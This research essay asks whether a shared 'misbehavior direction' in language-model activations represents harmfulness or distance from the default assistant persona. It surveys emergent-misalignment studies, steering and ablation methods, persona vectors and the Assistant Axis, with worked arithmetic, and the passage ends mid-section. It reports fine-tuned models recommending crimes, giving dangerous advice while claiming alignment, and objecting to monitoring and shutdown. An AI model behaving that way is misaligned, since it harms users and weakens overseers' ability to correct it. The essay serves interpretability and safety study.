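# Does a shared misbehavior direction in a language model track badness or departure from the assistant persona?

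## What a shared misbehavior direction is and why its meaning is disputed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record, average and alter while the model runs. A shared misbehavior direction is a single direction in the activations that is associated with many kinds of misbehavior, from dangerous medical advice to sexism to plans for crime. Several groups found such directions in 2025. Adding one to the activations of a well-behaved model makes the model misbehave, and removing one from the activations of a misbehaving model often makes it behave.

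The direction's meaning is less clear. On the good-versus-bad reading, it represents how harmful or benign the speaker is. On the departure reading, it represents how far the model is from its default assistant persona, the helpful character it plays unless asked to play another. The two readings are easy to confuse because a chatbot that suggests robbing a bank is both harmful and out of character.

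### Directions and how researchers use them

Each layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model used in much of this research, represents each token with 5,120 numbers. An example with two numbers per token is enough to show the arithmetic.

Researchers usually compute a direction from two sets of responses, one that shows some behavior and one that lacks it. They average the activations over the response tokens in each set, then subtract the second mean from the first. If the misbehaving responses average to $(5, 4)$ and the ordinary ones to $(2, 0)$, the difference is $d = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the vector of length 1 that points the same way is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

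The projection of an activation $h$ is how far it lies along the direction, $h \cdot u$. For $h = (2, 1)$, the projection is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations during generation and seeing how the output changes. Adding $d$ once turns $(2, 1)$ into $(5, 5)$ and raises the projection from 2 to 7. Projecting out, which many papers call ablation, removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For the same $h$, this leaves $h - (h \cdot u)\,u = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero.

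Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine of $(3, 4)$ with $(4, 3)$ is 0.96, and with $(4, -3)$ it is 0. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, so small values can still be above chance.

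Principal components summarize a collection of vectors. The first is the direction along which the vectors vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. For the four vectors $(3, 4)$, $(-3, -4)$, $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the first component is $u$, which accounts for 96% of the variance.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

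A language model is first trained to predict text, including novels, forum threads, speeches and code. To continue a story well, it has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the resulting model to an author who can write many different characters.

Developers turn this predictor into a chatbot by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's lines. A good prompt achieves part of this, and post-training does the rest by changing the model's weights. Post-training includes practice on curated conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it makes helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less so. The model can still play another character, such as a pirate, on request, but otherwise it defaults to the assistant.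 In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction that measures how close the model is to that default.

Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines one character from an existing repertoire, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, a model that stops playing the assistant can take on many other characters, plenty of them unpleasant.

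### Emergent misalignment

Most of this work starts from a finding that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned chat models, or trained them a little further, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. A "misaligned fine-tune" is a model that researchers have deliberately put in this state to study it.

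In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the request so that the user wanted it for a security course. Training on this version produced little of the broad misbehavior, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each dataset implies about the speaker. Someone who inserts vulnerabilities unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who supplies them for a class is being helpful.

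How often the misbehavior appears depends a lot on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% is probably the fairer guide to how broad the effect is. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored low on alignment and reasonably high on coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count.

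Later results are less clear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of twelve open models only two very large ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it consistently. The contrast with the educational control has also weakened. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf got misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, so if anything the educational version produced more misalignment. The first training update on insecure code did still push the model toward misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the first update on the educational version. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) showed that models trained on the educational data still misbehave a small fraction of the time if the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, mentions teaching a class on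 cybersecurity. The original model doesn't misbehave under the same prompt, so the educational training instilled at least some misbehavior that the right context can bring out.

Surface features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model with risky financial advice and then retrained it on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and training on the risky data again had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, the risky data could misalign the model again. These results don't refute emergent misalignment, but they do mean that a direction from one fine-tune may carry traces of that fine-tune's data, including its format and the length of its answers.

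### One direction for several fine-tunes

In June 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the direction behind the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.8% of the time. At each layer, they subtracted the fine-tuned model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones. Steering the original model along the resulting direction made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

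Soligo and colleagues also took a direction from one medical fine-tune and projected it out of a different model, fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports. That model's misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. They also built directions for particular kinds of misbehavior, such as sexism, which had cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.95 with the general direction. This is the main evidence that different kinds of bad behavior share a direction. A follow-up by the same team, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, offers a reason why training arrives at this shared direction. A model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow domain if training includes an extra penalty, but general misbehavior is the more stable and efficient solution.

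One result from June 2025 is harder to reconcile with the others. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. Soligo and colleagues caused broad misbehavior with a single minimal adapter, which in effect adds one fixed vector to the activations at a strength that varies from token to token. Yet the cosine between this vector and the difference-of-means direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

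Two quite different vectors therefore both make the model misbehave. Soligo and colleagues found some support for two explanations. The vectors may share a small component that affects behavior and differ mostly in ways that don't. Removing the difference-of-means direction from the adapter's vector cut misbehavior by 30%, while projecting it out of the activations at that layer cut it by 76%. Alternatively, later layers may turn different inputs into similar results, since the changes that the two vectors cause further downstream had a cosine of 0.42. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes a similar case in sycophancy, which is agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Vectors for critical characters such as a skeptic or a judge achieved 68% of the reduction of a purpose-built vector in one model and 98% in another, although their cosine with that vector was low. A low cosine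 shows that two directions differ geometrically, but not that they work by different mechanisms, so cosines alone can't establish what a direction means.

The most serious challenge to a shared direction comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the same method to extract directions from models fine-tuned on a wider range of data. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, in line with the earlier work, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format accounts for a good part of the difference, since rewriting the bad medical advice as code lowered its similarity with the original to 0.46 in a Qwen model. In the transfer test, projecting out the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while projecting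 out the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%.

Other results support convergence, but mostly in the cases where Li and colleagues would expect it. Nadaf found that independently trained misaligned fine-tunes, all using advice data (medical, financial, sports), share a direction at 0.90, against 0.11 for a chance baseline. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the misalignment directions of three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model back to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three head locations recurred, and activations there could partly replace one another across the fine-tunes. The sharing looks solid among models that learned from bad advice in a chat format, but doubtful beyond them. Calling such a direction general would require knowing which fine-tunes it came from and testing it on one with a different format.

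### Vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

In July 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted "persona vectors" for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, without any harmful fine-tuning. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which combines five pairs of system prompts with 20 questions chosen to bring out the trait. One prompt in each pair is meant to elicit the trait and the other to suppress it. The vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two kinds of prompt, and steering with it induces the trait. Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors also respond to training data and to examples in the conversation, which links the character produced by prompting to the character produced by fine-tuning.

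These vectors form before the model is trained to be an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed them through the training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and could extract working ones after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from the early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. This fits the idea that post-training suppresses other characters without deleting them. It doesn't show whether a model sorts those characters by how bad they are or by how unlike an assistant they are, since the assistant persona didn't exist that early in training.

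Izawa and colleagues report a result that doesn't fit well with a purely moral interpretation. In two models, they looked for the attention heads that contribute most to each trait vector, including vectors for the harmless traits of humor, passion, and the chronic helplessness of a "loser" character. Within each model, the same three heads contributed most to every trait, so their function is broader than harm. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke persona vectors into smaller features and found that one for elaborate, dramatic prose, possibly a general sign of role-play, was among the ten closest to both the evil vector and the hallucination vector. The match was loose, with cosines below 0.4, so this finding is only suggestive.

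### Two candidate meanings

The direction is hard to interpret because the misbehaving samples in these studies often stop sounding like the assistant as well. The persona vector method guarantees this, since it compares responses from a model instructed to play someone evil with responses from a model much closer to its normal self. Fine-tuning can have the same effect without such an instruction. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which also reports a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o, describes a reasoning model, o3-mini, that sometimes recalled its role as ChatGPT before training on wrong answers and occasionally took itself for a "bad boy persona" afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that harmful fine-tuning weakens features linked to assistant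 identity. However, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found fine-tuned models that do harm while still describing themselves as aligned AI systems.

One of Li and colleagues' training sets contains nothing harmful. In it, the assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The misalignment direction from that fine-tune had a cosine of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice. This shows that training a model to be odd, without harmful examples, can lead it to the misbehavior direction. It does not show that unpopular tastes themselves lie on that direction, because both directions come from answers that a judge scored as misaligned.

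A difference of means cannot show whether the direction tracks badness or departure from the assistant persona, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of responses. In the toy example, suppose the first number measures how harmful the speaker is and the second measures how far the speaker is from the default assistant. The direction $(3, 4)$ then has a cosine of 0.6 with pure harm and 0.8 with pure departure. Steering along it makes the model more harmful by 3 units, and projecting it out of the average misbehaving response, $(5, 4)$, reduces harm from 5 to about 1.3. The direction therefore passes both standard tests, steering and projection, even though it is closer to departure than to harm.

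## Stating the two readings so that they predict different things

The good-versus-bad reading and the departure reading make different predictions about a model playing a harmless pirate and about a courteous assistant that gives dangerous advice. Testing them on such cases requires clear definitions of "in character" and "far from the assistant."

### Four kinds of response

Lu and colleagues describe the character that post-training produces as helpful, honest and harmless. If harmlessness is part of the character by definition, every harmful answer is out of character and the departure reading can't be wrong. Testing it requires a definition of the character that leaves harm out. One such definition counts a response as in character if the model presents itself as an AI assistant and handles the request in that role, even if the answer is harmful. Lu and colleagues labeled role-play responses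 in a similar way, by whether the model still identified itself as an AI and how fully it took on the assigned role.

| | In character | Out of character |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | An ordinary helpful answer | A pirate's sound recipe for fish stew |
| **Harmful** | Dangerous medical advice in the assistant's usual tone | A villain's plan for a robbery |

The good-versus-bad reading predicts that the shared misbehavior direction separates the rows, grouping the pirate with the ordinary answer and the bad medical adviser with the villain. The departure reading predicts that it separates the columns, grouping the pirate with the villain and the adviser with the ordinary answer. Comparing only ordinary answers with villainous ones can't distinguish the readings, no matter how many samples are used.

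A direction can also seem to track morality only because of the persona the model is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a "preference vector" that Gilg and colleagues found. When the model plays its default assistant persona, its activations project strongly onto this vector for creative writing but not for writing a phishing email. When it plays an evil persona, they project strongly onto it for phishing. The vector tracks what the current persona likes, but someone who tested only the default assistant might conclude that it separates good tasks from bad ones. A test of the good-versus-bad reading therefore needs several personas.

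### Three versions of the departure reading

The simplest version of the departure reading treats departure as position along one line. The obvious candidate for that line is the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues computed by subtracting the mean of the role vectors from the default assistant's mean activation. Each role vector is the average activation for a prompted character, such as a jester or an editor. If this version is right, the misbehavior direction is roughly the Assistant Axis reversed. Characters at the same point on the line should then have the same projection onto the misbehavior direction, even if one is an angel and the other a demon, and pushing a model along the line away from the assistant should be enough to make it misbehave.

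Another version of the departure reading measures distance from the assistant in any direction. Lu and colleagues' results show why this differs from position along a single direction. They computed the principal components of the role vectors, which define a "persona space", and located the default assistant on each of the first ten. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component, so nearly all roles lie to one side of it and position along that component works as a measure of distance. On the other nine, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end, with roles on both sides. In the Qwen and Llama models, for example, the second component runs from collective characters such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager. A projection that rises toward the swarm falls toward the teenager, so no single direction can measure distance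 from a point between them.

Suppose the default assistant is at $(3, 0)$, where the first number is position on the line. Characters at $(-1, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$ are both 4 units away, but the one at $(3, 4)$ hasn't moved along the line. The distance version predicts equal misbehavior from both, while the line version predicts it only from the character at $(-1, 0)$. For the distance version, "any direction" would have to mean any direction within persona space, not in the full activations, because Nadaf saw no misalignment after adding a random vector to an untouched model at the same strengths at which a misalignment vector caused it.

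On the permission version, leaving the assistant makes harm possible, but the character that replaces it decides whether harm occurs. If the default assistant does almost no harm, then

$$\text{harm rate} \approx \text{share of responses outside the default} \times \text{harm rate of the characters adopted}.$$

If a model leaves the default half the time, and the characters it adopts do harm in 1% of their responses, its harm rate is 0.5%. If those characters do harm in 80% of their responses, the rate is 40%. The line and distance versions predict no such gap when the two sets of characters are equally far from the default.

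The permission version is supported partly by evidence that a model leaving the assistant persona can move to more than one other persona. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three stable regions of persona space, which are the assistant, an evil persona, and "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious and that some users bring out over long conversations. Aura is far from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, but its behavior differs from the evil persona's. They cite work by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 600 short exchanges containing claims that it is conscious. The model's outputs then included objections to monitoring and shutdown and requests for autonomy. Those are safety problems too, so Aura isn't a clean example of a harmless character, but they are very different from recommending crimes.

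Beckmann and Butlin also describe a result from Berczi and Kim, in which an assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests but a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona doesn't. This fits the permission version if the assistant persona still controls the model's behavior during the shallow performance. It also complicates the four cells, because the shallow Voldemort sounds unlike the assistant but makes the same choices, so tone alone is a poor measure of departure.

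Some evidence points against the permission version. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, without any chat formatting, and it changed the subject every time. If leaving the dialogue were enough to make harm possible, the model should sometimes have continued the document. But the assistant persona may still have been present. In another test, the model completed a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant a probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The assistant's preferences evidently affect text that isn't the assistant's own, so removing the chat format doesn't guarantee departure from the persona.

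The versions make these predictions, where "high" means a projection toward misbehavior:

| Reading | Harmful, in character | Harmless, out of character | Pushing the model away from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-versus-bad | High | Low | Adds harm only if the speaker also becomes worse |
| Departure, line version | Low | High if the character is far along the line | Adds harm whatever the character |
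| Departure, distance version | Low | High for some characters, since one direction captures distance only partly | Adds harm, including for moves at right angles to the line |
| Departure, permission version | Low | High | Adds harm only if the new character is harmful |

The permission version is easy to confuse with the good-versus-bad reading because both predict that a kindly bard will behave well. But the permission version predicts that the bard's projection onto the shared direction will be high, while the good-versus-bad reading predicts that it will be low.

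### Why overlap between the directions cannot decide

Computing the cosine between the misbehavior direction and the assistant direction does not settle which reading is correct, as a toy model shows.

Each response gets a harm coordinate $g$, which is $+1$ if it is harmless and $-1$ if it is harmful, and a character coordinate $s$, which is $+1$ if it is in character and $-1$ if it is out of character. The default assistant is at $(1, 1)$. Every misbehaving response has $g = -1$. If a share $q$ of them is out of character, their average is $(-1,\ 1 - 2q)$. Subtracting this from the default gives a misbehavior direction of $(2, 2q)$. This reverses the usual order of subtraction so that both directions in the comparison point toward the default.

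For the assistant direction, suppose that all the roles are out of character and a share $p$ of them is harmful. Their average is $(1 - 2p,\ -1)$, and the default minus this average is $(2p, 2)$. The cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{(2)(2p) + (2q)(2)}{\sqrt{4 + 4q^2}\,\sqrt{4p^2 + 4}} = \frac{p + q}{\sqrt{(1 + p^2)(1 + q^2)}}.$$

If a fifth of the roles are harmful and half the misbehaving samples are out of character, then $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.5$, and the cosine is 0.61. Harm and character are independent coordinates at right angles to each other, so the overlap comes entirely from the choice of samples. The cosine can't be negative, because the default is at the favorable end of both coordinates and no other set of responses can be higher on either. It reaches 1 if every role is harmful and every misbehaving sample is out of character.

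Nadaf measured an overlap of 0.565 between a misalignment structure and the assistant direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The toy model gives about the same value when $p = 0.14$ and $q = 0.5$, and again when $p = 0.43$ and $q = 0.2$. The match is only illustrative, because Nadaf compared activations on identical text after prompts describing the speaker as reckless or cautious. Still, an overlap of that size is unsurprising even if the language model represents harm and character separately.

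The toy model leaves out topic, style and length, which real activations also carry. It also gives harm and character equal weight, which may not be true of a real model. If the harm coordinate is twice as long, the cosine at the same $p$ and $q$ is 0.59, and if it is half as long, the cosine is 0.77.

Better comparison sets would remove the overlap in this example. Comparing the misbehaving samples with harmless samples that are out of character equally often, instead of with the default, cancels the character terms. The misbehavior direction becomes $(2, 0)$, and at $p = 0.2$ its cosine with the assistant direction falls to 0.20. If the cast also includes only harmless roles, the assistant direction becomes $(0, 2)$ and the cosine falls to zero. Any overlap that remained in a real model after both corrections would need another explanation.

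The mixed cells are informative even without those corrections. At $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the harmless pirate projects to −0.78 on the misbehavior direction and the bad medical adviser to 0.78, so the adviser looks worse. On the assistant direction, the order reverses, with the pirate at 0.45 and the adviser at −0.45. The comparison fails if every misbehaving sample is out of character, because the misbehavior direction is then $(2, 2)$ and both the pirate and the adviser project to zero on it.

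### The argument from odd training data

One argument for the departure reading comes from an experiment done in an afternoon. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, J Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 harmless answers about excrement. In one example, the assistant is asked how a farmer might improve crop yield and recommends manure. Bostock then asked the model each of the eight selected questions from Betley's study 200 times. Harmful answers were rare, but much more common than in the original model. Some were unrelated to the training topic, such as a wish to hack into government systems and a suggestion to mix household cleaning products.

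A commenter under Bostock's post suggested that pretraining on many chatbot transcripts gives models a firm expectation of how chat assistants talk. The fine-tuning answers don't fit that expectation, so they are evidence that the speaker is not an ordinary assistant. On this account, dropping the assistant persona entirely would be a large change after so much post-training. Becoming the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people like to bring out with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) would be a smaller change that still explains the data.

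To show that models learn the normal assistant persona in pretraining, the commenter had DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has had no chat training, imitate chatbots answering Betley's questions. The examples were mostly ordinary assistant replies, though the commenter picked each one from a handful of candidates. One output in about 30 looked like emergent misalignment, so the base model seems able to produce the evil version too.

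The experiment is weaker evidence for departure than it first appears. Owain Evans, who worked on Betley's study, noted in the comments that benign fine-tuning can also produce 1 to 2% misaligned answers on these questions. Bostock then trained a control model on normal answers to the same prompts, and it did not reach the same level of harm. But the normal answers had a starting loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, of about 3, against about 6 for the excrement answers. Both ended near 1, so training on the excrement answers changed the model more.

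Another commenter's variation separates how surprising the answers are from the character they suggest. The commenter recast the answers in mystical language, so that the excrement and the person walking past it become "the same awareness". These answers were even more surprising, with a starting loss of about 7, but they produced less misalignment than Bostock's. If harm grew with distance from normal assistant behavior, they should have produced at least as much. The result is easy to explain under the permission version, because a mystic is strange without being hostile. However, this was a single informal run, and loss is only a rough measure of distance in persona space.

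Others in the thread suggested that the model's representations of "normal" and "aligned" are partly entangled, or that crude answers activate a harmfulness feature that training then strengthens. The harmfulness explanation falls under the good-versus-bad reading, and measuring that feature before and after fine-tuning would test it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #132 Part 2*, tentatively generalized Bostock's result, suggesting that almost any clearly undesirable output that conflicts with the assistant persona may be able to break current alignment methods, or even reverse their effect. Those methods would then be very brittle and depend heavily on keeping the persona in place. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* is closer to the permission version, since a model that has lost a filter can do harm without having acquired a wish to.

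### Fine-tuning as a change of character

The persona selection model makes the forum argument more precise. As Marks and colleagues state it, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over possible characters, including different hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each training example is then evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses under which the assistant would have given that answer. The result is still a distribution, so context and chance affect which assistant appears in a given conversation.

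A calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless data could lead to an evil assistant. Suppose the model starts by assigning 98% probability to a careful assistant, 1.5% to a hostile one and 0.5% to a harmless eccentric. It is then trained on an answer that the careful assistant would give with probability 0.001 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The new probabilities are about 33%, 50% and 17%. The answer favors the hostile assistant and the eccentric equally, so the hostile one ends up more probable only because it was three times as likely to begin with, which is what the forum argument assumes about chatbot transcripts. If the hostile assistant would give the answer with probability only 0.01, as might be true of mystical remarks, its probability rises to about 9% instead.

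On this account, departure needn't be harmful. Marks and colleagues cite a model that Betley and colleagues trained to use archaic names for birds. It began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. Its character changed a lot, but without the malice that insecure code implies. The persona selection model is closest to the permission version, because the outcome depends on which character the data implies.

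But it doesn't require the model to stop being an assistant. Fine-tuning changes what the assistant is like, and a malicious assistant can still introduce itself as an AI and answer in the usual format. Weckauff and colleagues' fine-tuned models are consistent with this, since they do harm while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. Under the definition of character used for the four cells, their answers are harmful and in character, so the departure reading predicts a low projection for them.

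### The reply from the good-versus-bad side

The good-versus-bad reading is implicit in much of the writing about these results. Zershaaneh Qureshi introduces a 2026 interview with Owain Evans by saying that his team found a "dial" inside AI models that controls how evil they are. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* presents its direction as a representation of general misalignment that developers could use for monitoring.

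Pretraining text provides some of the better evidence for the badness reading. According to Marks and colleagues, the "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Those characters aren't departing from a chat assistant, and a feature that tracked only departure should be about as active on quotations from poets and pirates. Marks and colleagues also report that the persona vector for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are mostly about bad conduct. Both results concern particular features, though, not a difference-of-means direction.

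The good-versus-bad reading can also explain a correlation between departure and harm, so finding that models misbehave more when pushed away from the assistant is not enough to establish the departure reading. Developers trained the assistant to be harmless, so leaving it should correlate with harm. In the toy model, training put the default at the harmless end of $g$, and a share $p$ of the other characters is harmful. Moving from the default to a random character then raises the chance of harm from zero to $p$, even if the misbehavior direction represents only harm.

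The reply can't explain every possible harm rate, because it implies that the rate after a push should match the harmfulness of the characters the model adopts. If bards and librarians recommended poison as often as villains do, the assistant's harmless training wouldn't explain it, and the line version would look much stronger.

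## Measuring how far a model is from its default assistant persona

Testing whether the direction tracks departure from the assistant persona requires a measure of departure that isn't defined by harm. The main candidate is the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues built it by having models play hundreds of characters and comparing the resulting activations with those of the default assistant. No step selects for harm, but the choice of characters could still cause the axis to partly measure it.

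### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. For each model, they took these steps:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, from gamer to oracle to hive, and five system prompts for each role.
2. They prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Every role got the same questions, so each produced 1,200 responses.
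3. They collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions from the default assistant. Four system prompts told the model to behave normally (one was "Respond as yourself"), and a fifth run had no system prompt.
4. A second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged how fully each response took on its role. A response was full role-play if it never mentioned being an AI, and partial role-play if the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. The team dropped the other responses and kept a role only if it had at least ten of one kind.
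5. They averaged the activations over the response tokens to get role vectors, usually at the model's middle layer. A role could contribute two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and each model ended up with between 377 and 463.
6. They subtracted the mean role vector from every role vector and computed the principal components.
7. They subtracted the mean of the full role-play vectors from the mean default activation.

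The last step gives the Assistant Axis:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the mean default activation and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the full role-play vectors. A higher projection onto $a$ means the model is closer to the assistant persona.

The judge assesses whether the model is playing the assigned character, regardless of whether it behaves well. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure in 31 languages with a rubric that makes this explicit. A model that refuses to answer still counts as fully playing the role if it refuses in character. This is close to the definition of character that the four-cell test needs, since role-plays of a saint and a murderer both pass.

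The choice of models limits the results. None of the three was a frontier model when Lu and colleagues published, or a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. None was tested as a reasoning model either, because the team switched off Qwen's option to think before answering. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extends one finding to a set of models that includes three reasoning models. Eight persona vectors effectively spanned only about two to four dimensions in those models. This supports the idea that persona space is compact, but it doesn't show where the assistant persona lies in that space.

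### The geometry of persona space

A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but role vectors differ mainly along relatively few. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance among them in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Persona space accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary assistant responses from a chat dataset. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response.

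Lu and colleagues compared components across models by measuring how closely each role aligned with the component in each model, then correlating those values between models. Cosine similarity wouldn't work here because each model has its own coordinates. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was only 0.56 even between Qwen and Llama. The first component is also the only one of the top ten with the default assistant near its edge.

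The agreement on the first component is strong evidence that the three models sort these roles in the same way. It is weaker evidence about characters in general, because all three models played the same roles and answered the same questions.

### The contrast vector and the first component

Steps 6 and 7 produce two measures of closeness to the assistant, the first principal component and the contrast vector $a$. Their cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. This is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.71 are still 45 degrees apart, and only half of the contrast vector's squared length lies along the first component.

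The first component and the contrast vector can give different distances from the default. Suppose two numbers describe each speaker. The first measures how much the speaker sounds like a consultant, and the second is 3 for anyone playing a character and 0 for the default assistant. The default is at $(3, 0)$, and three roles are at $(2, 3)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(-2, 3)$. The roles differ only in the first number, so their first component is $(1, 0)$. Their mean is $(0, 3)$, so the contrast vector is $(3, -3)$, and its cosine with the first component is 0.71. A character at $(3, 3)$, who sounds as much like a consultant as the default does, has the same value as the default along the first component but a different value along the contrast vector.

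Centering the role vectors removes whatever all the roles have in common, so the first component can't capture the difference between playing a character and playing none. The contrast vector captures that difference, but it also captures any incidental difference between the default and role-play responses, such as their length. Researchers should therefore compare a misbehavior direction with both. If it aligns with the contrast vector but not the first component, the overlap comes from something that separates the default from role-play in general, and they should rule out incidental differences before interpreting it further.

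Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release in the same family as one of their main models, they found that the default assistant was not at an end of the first component, and that the component did not clearly distinguish assistant-like roles.

The common description of the axis as the leading component of persona space is too strong, given the result for Llama 3.1. That description appears in the abstract of the January 2026 paper and in the plain-language summary from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the abstract they published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Lu and colleagues mention only "an Assistant Axis" in the models' activation space. This shorter wording is safer, though it isn't a retraction.

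### How the cast shapes the result

The contrast vector depends on the average role. In the toy model, increasing the share of villains in the cast increases the vector's overlap with a misbehavior direction.

Results from Yoo and colleagues suggest that villain roles contribute little to the published axis for Qwen 3 32B. They drew 30 roles and 50 questions at random from the original lists, and the resulting English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one. The cosine between two of their own independent runs was only slightly higher, at 0.969. The 30 roles include an angel, a caregiver, a musician and a geographer, and the closest to a villain is a hacker. A set of roles with almost no wrongdoers gives nearly the same direction as the full set, so the choice of roles does not make the axis a measure of harm.

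A skewed set of roles changes the direction. When Yoo and colleagues used the persona vector method to contrast the assistant with only five roles from the far end of the axis, the cosine with the published axis fell to 0.831. Papers also use the name "assistant axis" for vectors computed from different inputs. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026) computes its axis from 88 traits instead of 275 roles. It also includes a random vector in its comparisons, a useful control for anyone comparing directions.

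Principal components are more sensitive to the set of personas, because they describe how the personas differ from one another. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) applies the same centering and component analysis to personas chosen for deception and sycophancy, so there is no particular reason to expect its first component to measure closeness to the assistant. When *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) mapped 171 emotions in a Gemma model, the first component ran from optimistic and kind to terrified and hysterical, and accounted for 26.7% of the variance. What the first component measures therefore depends partly on what the researcher chose to map.

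### Which default, which language and which layer

Lu and colleagues told the model to be itself in most of their default runs, while Yoo and colleagues used no system prompt. The two English axes were nearly identical, so this choice seems to matter little, at least in Qwen.

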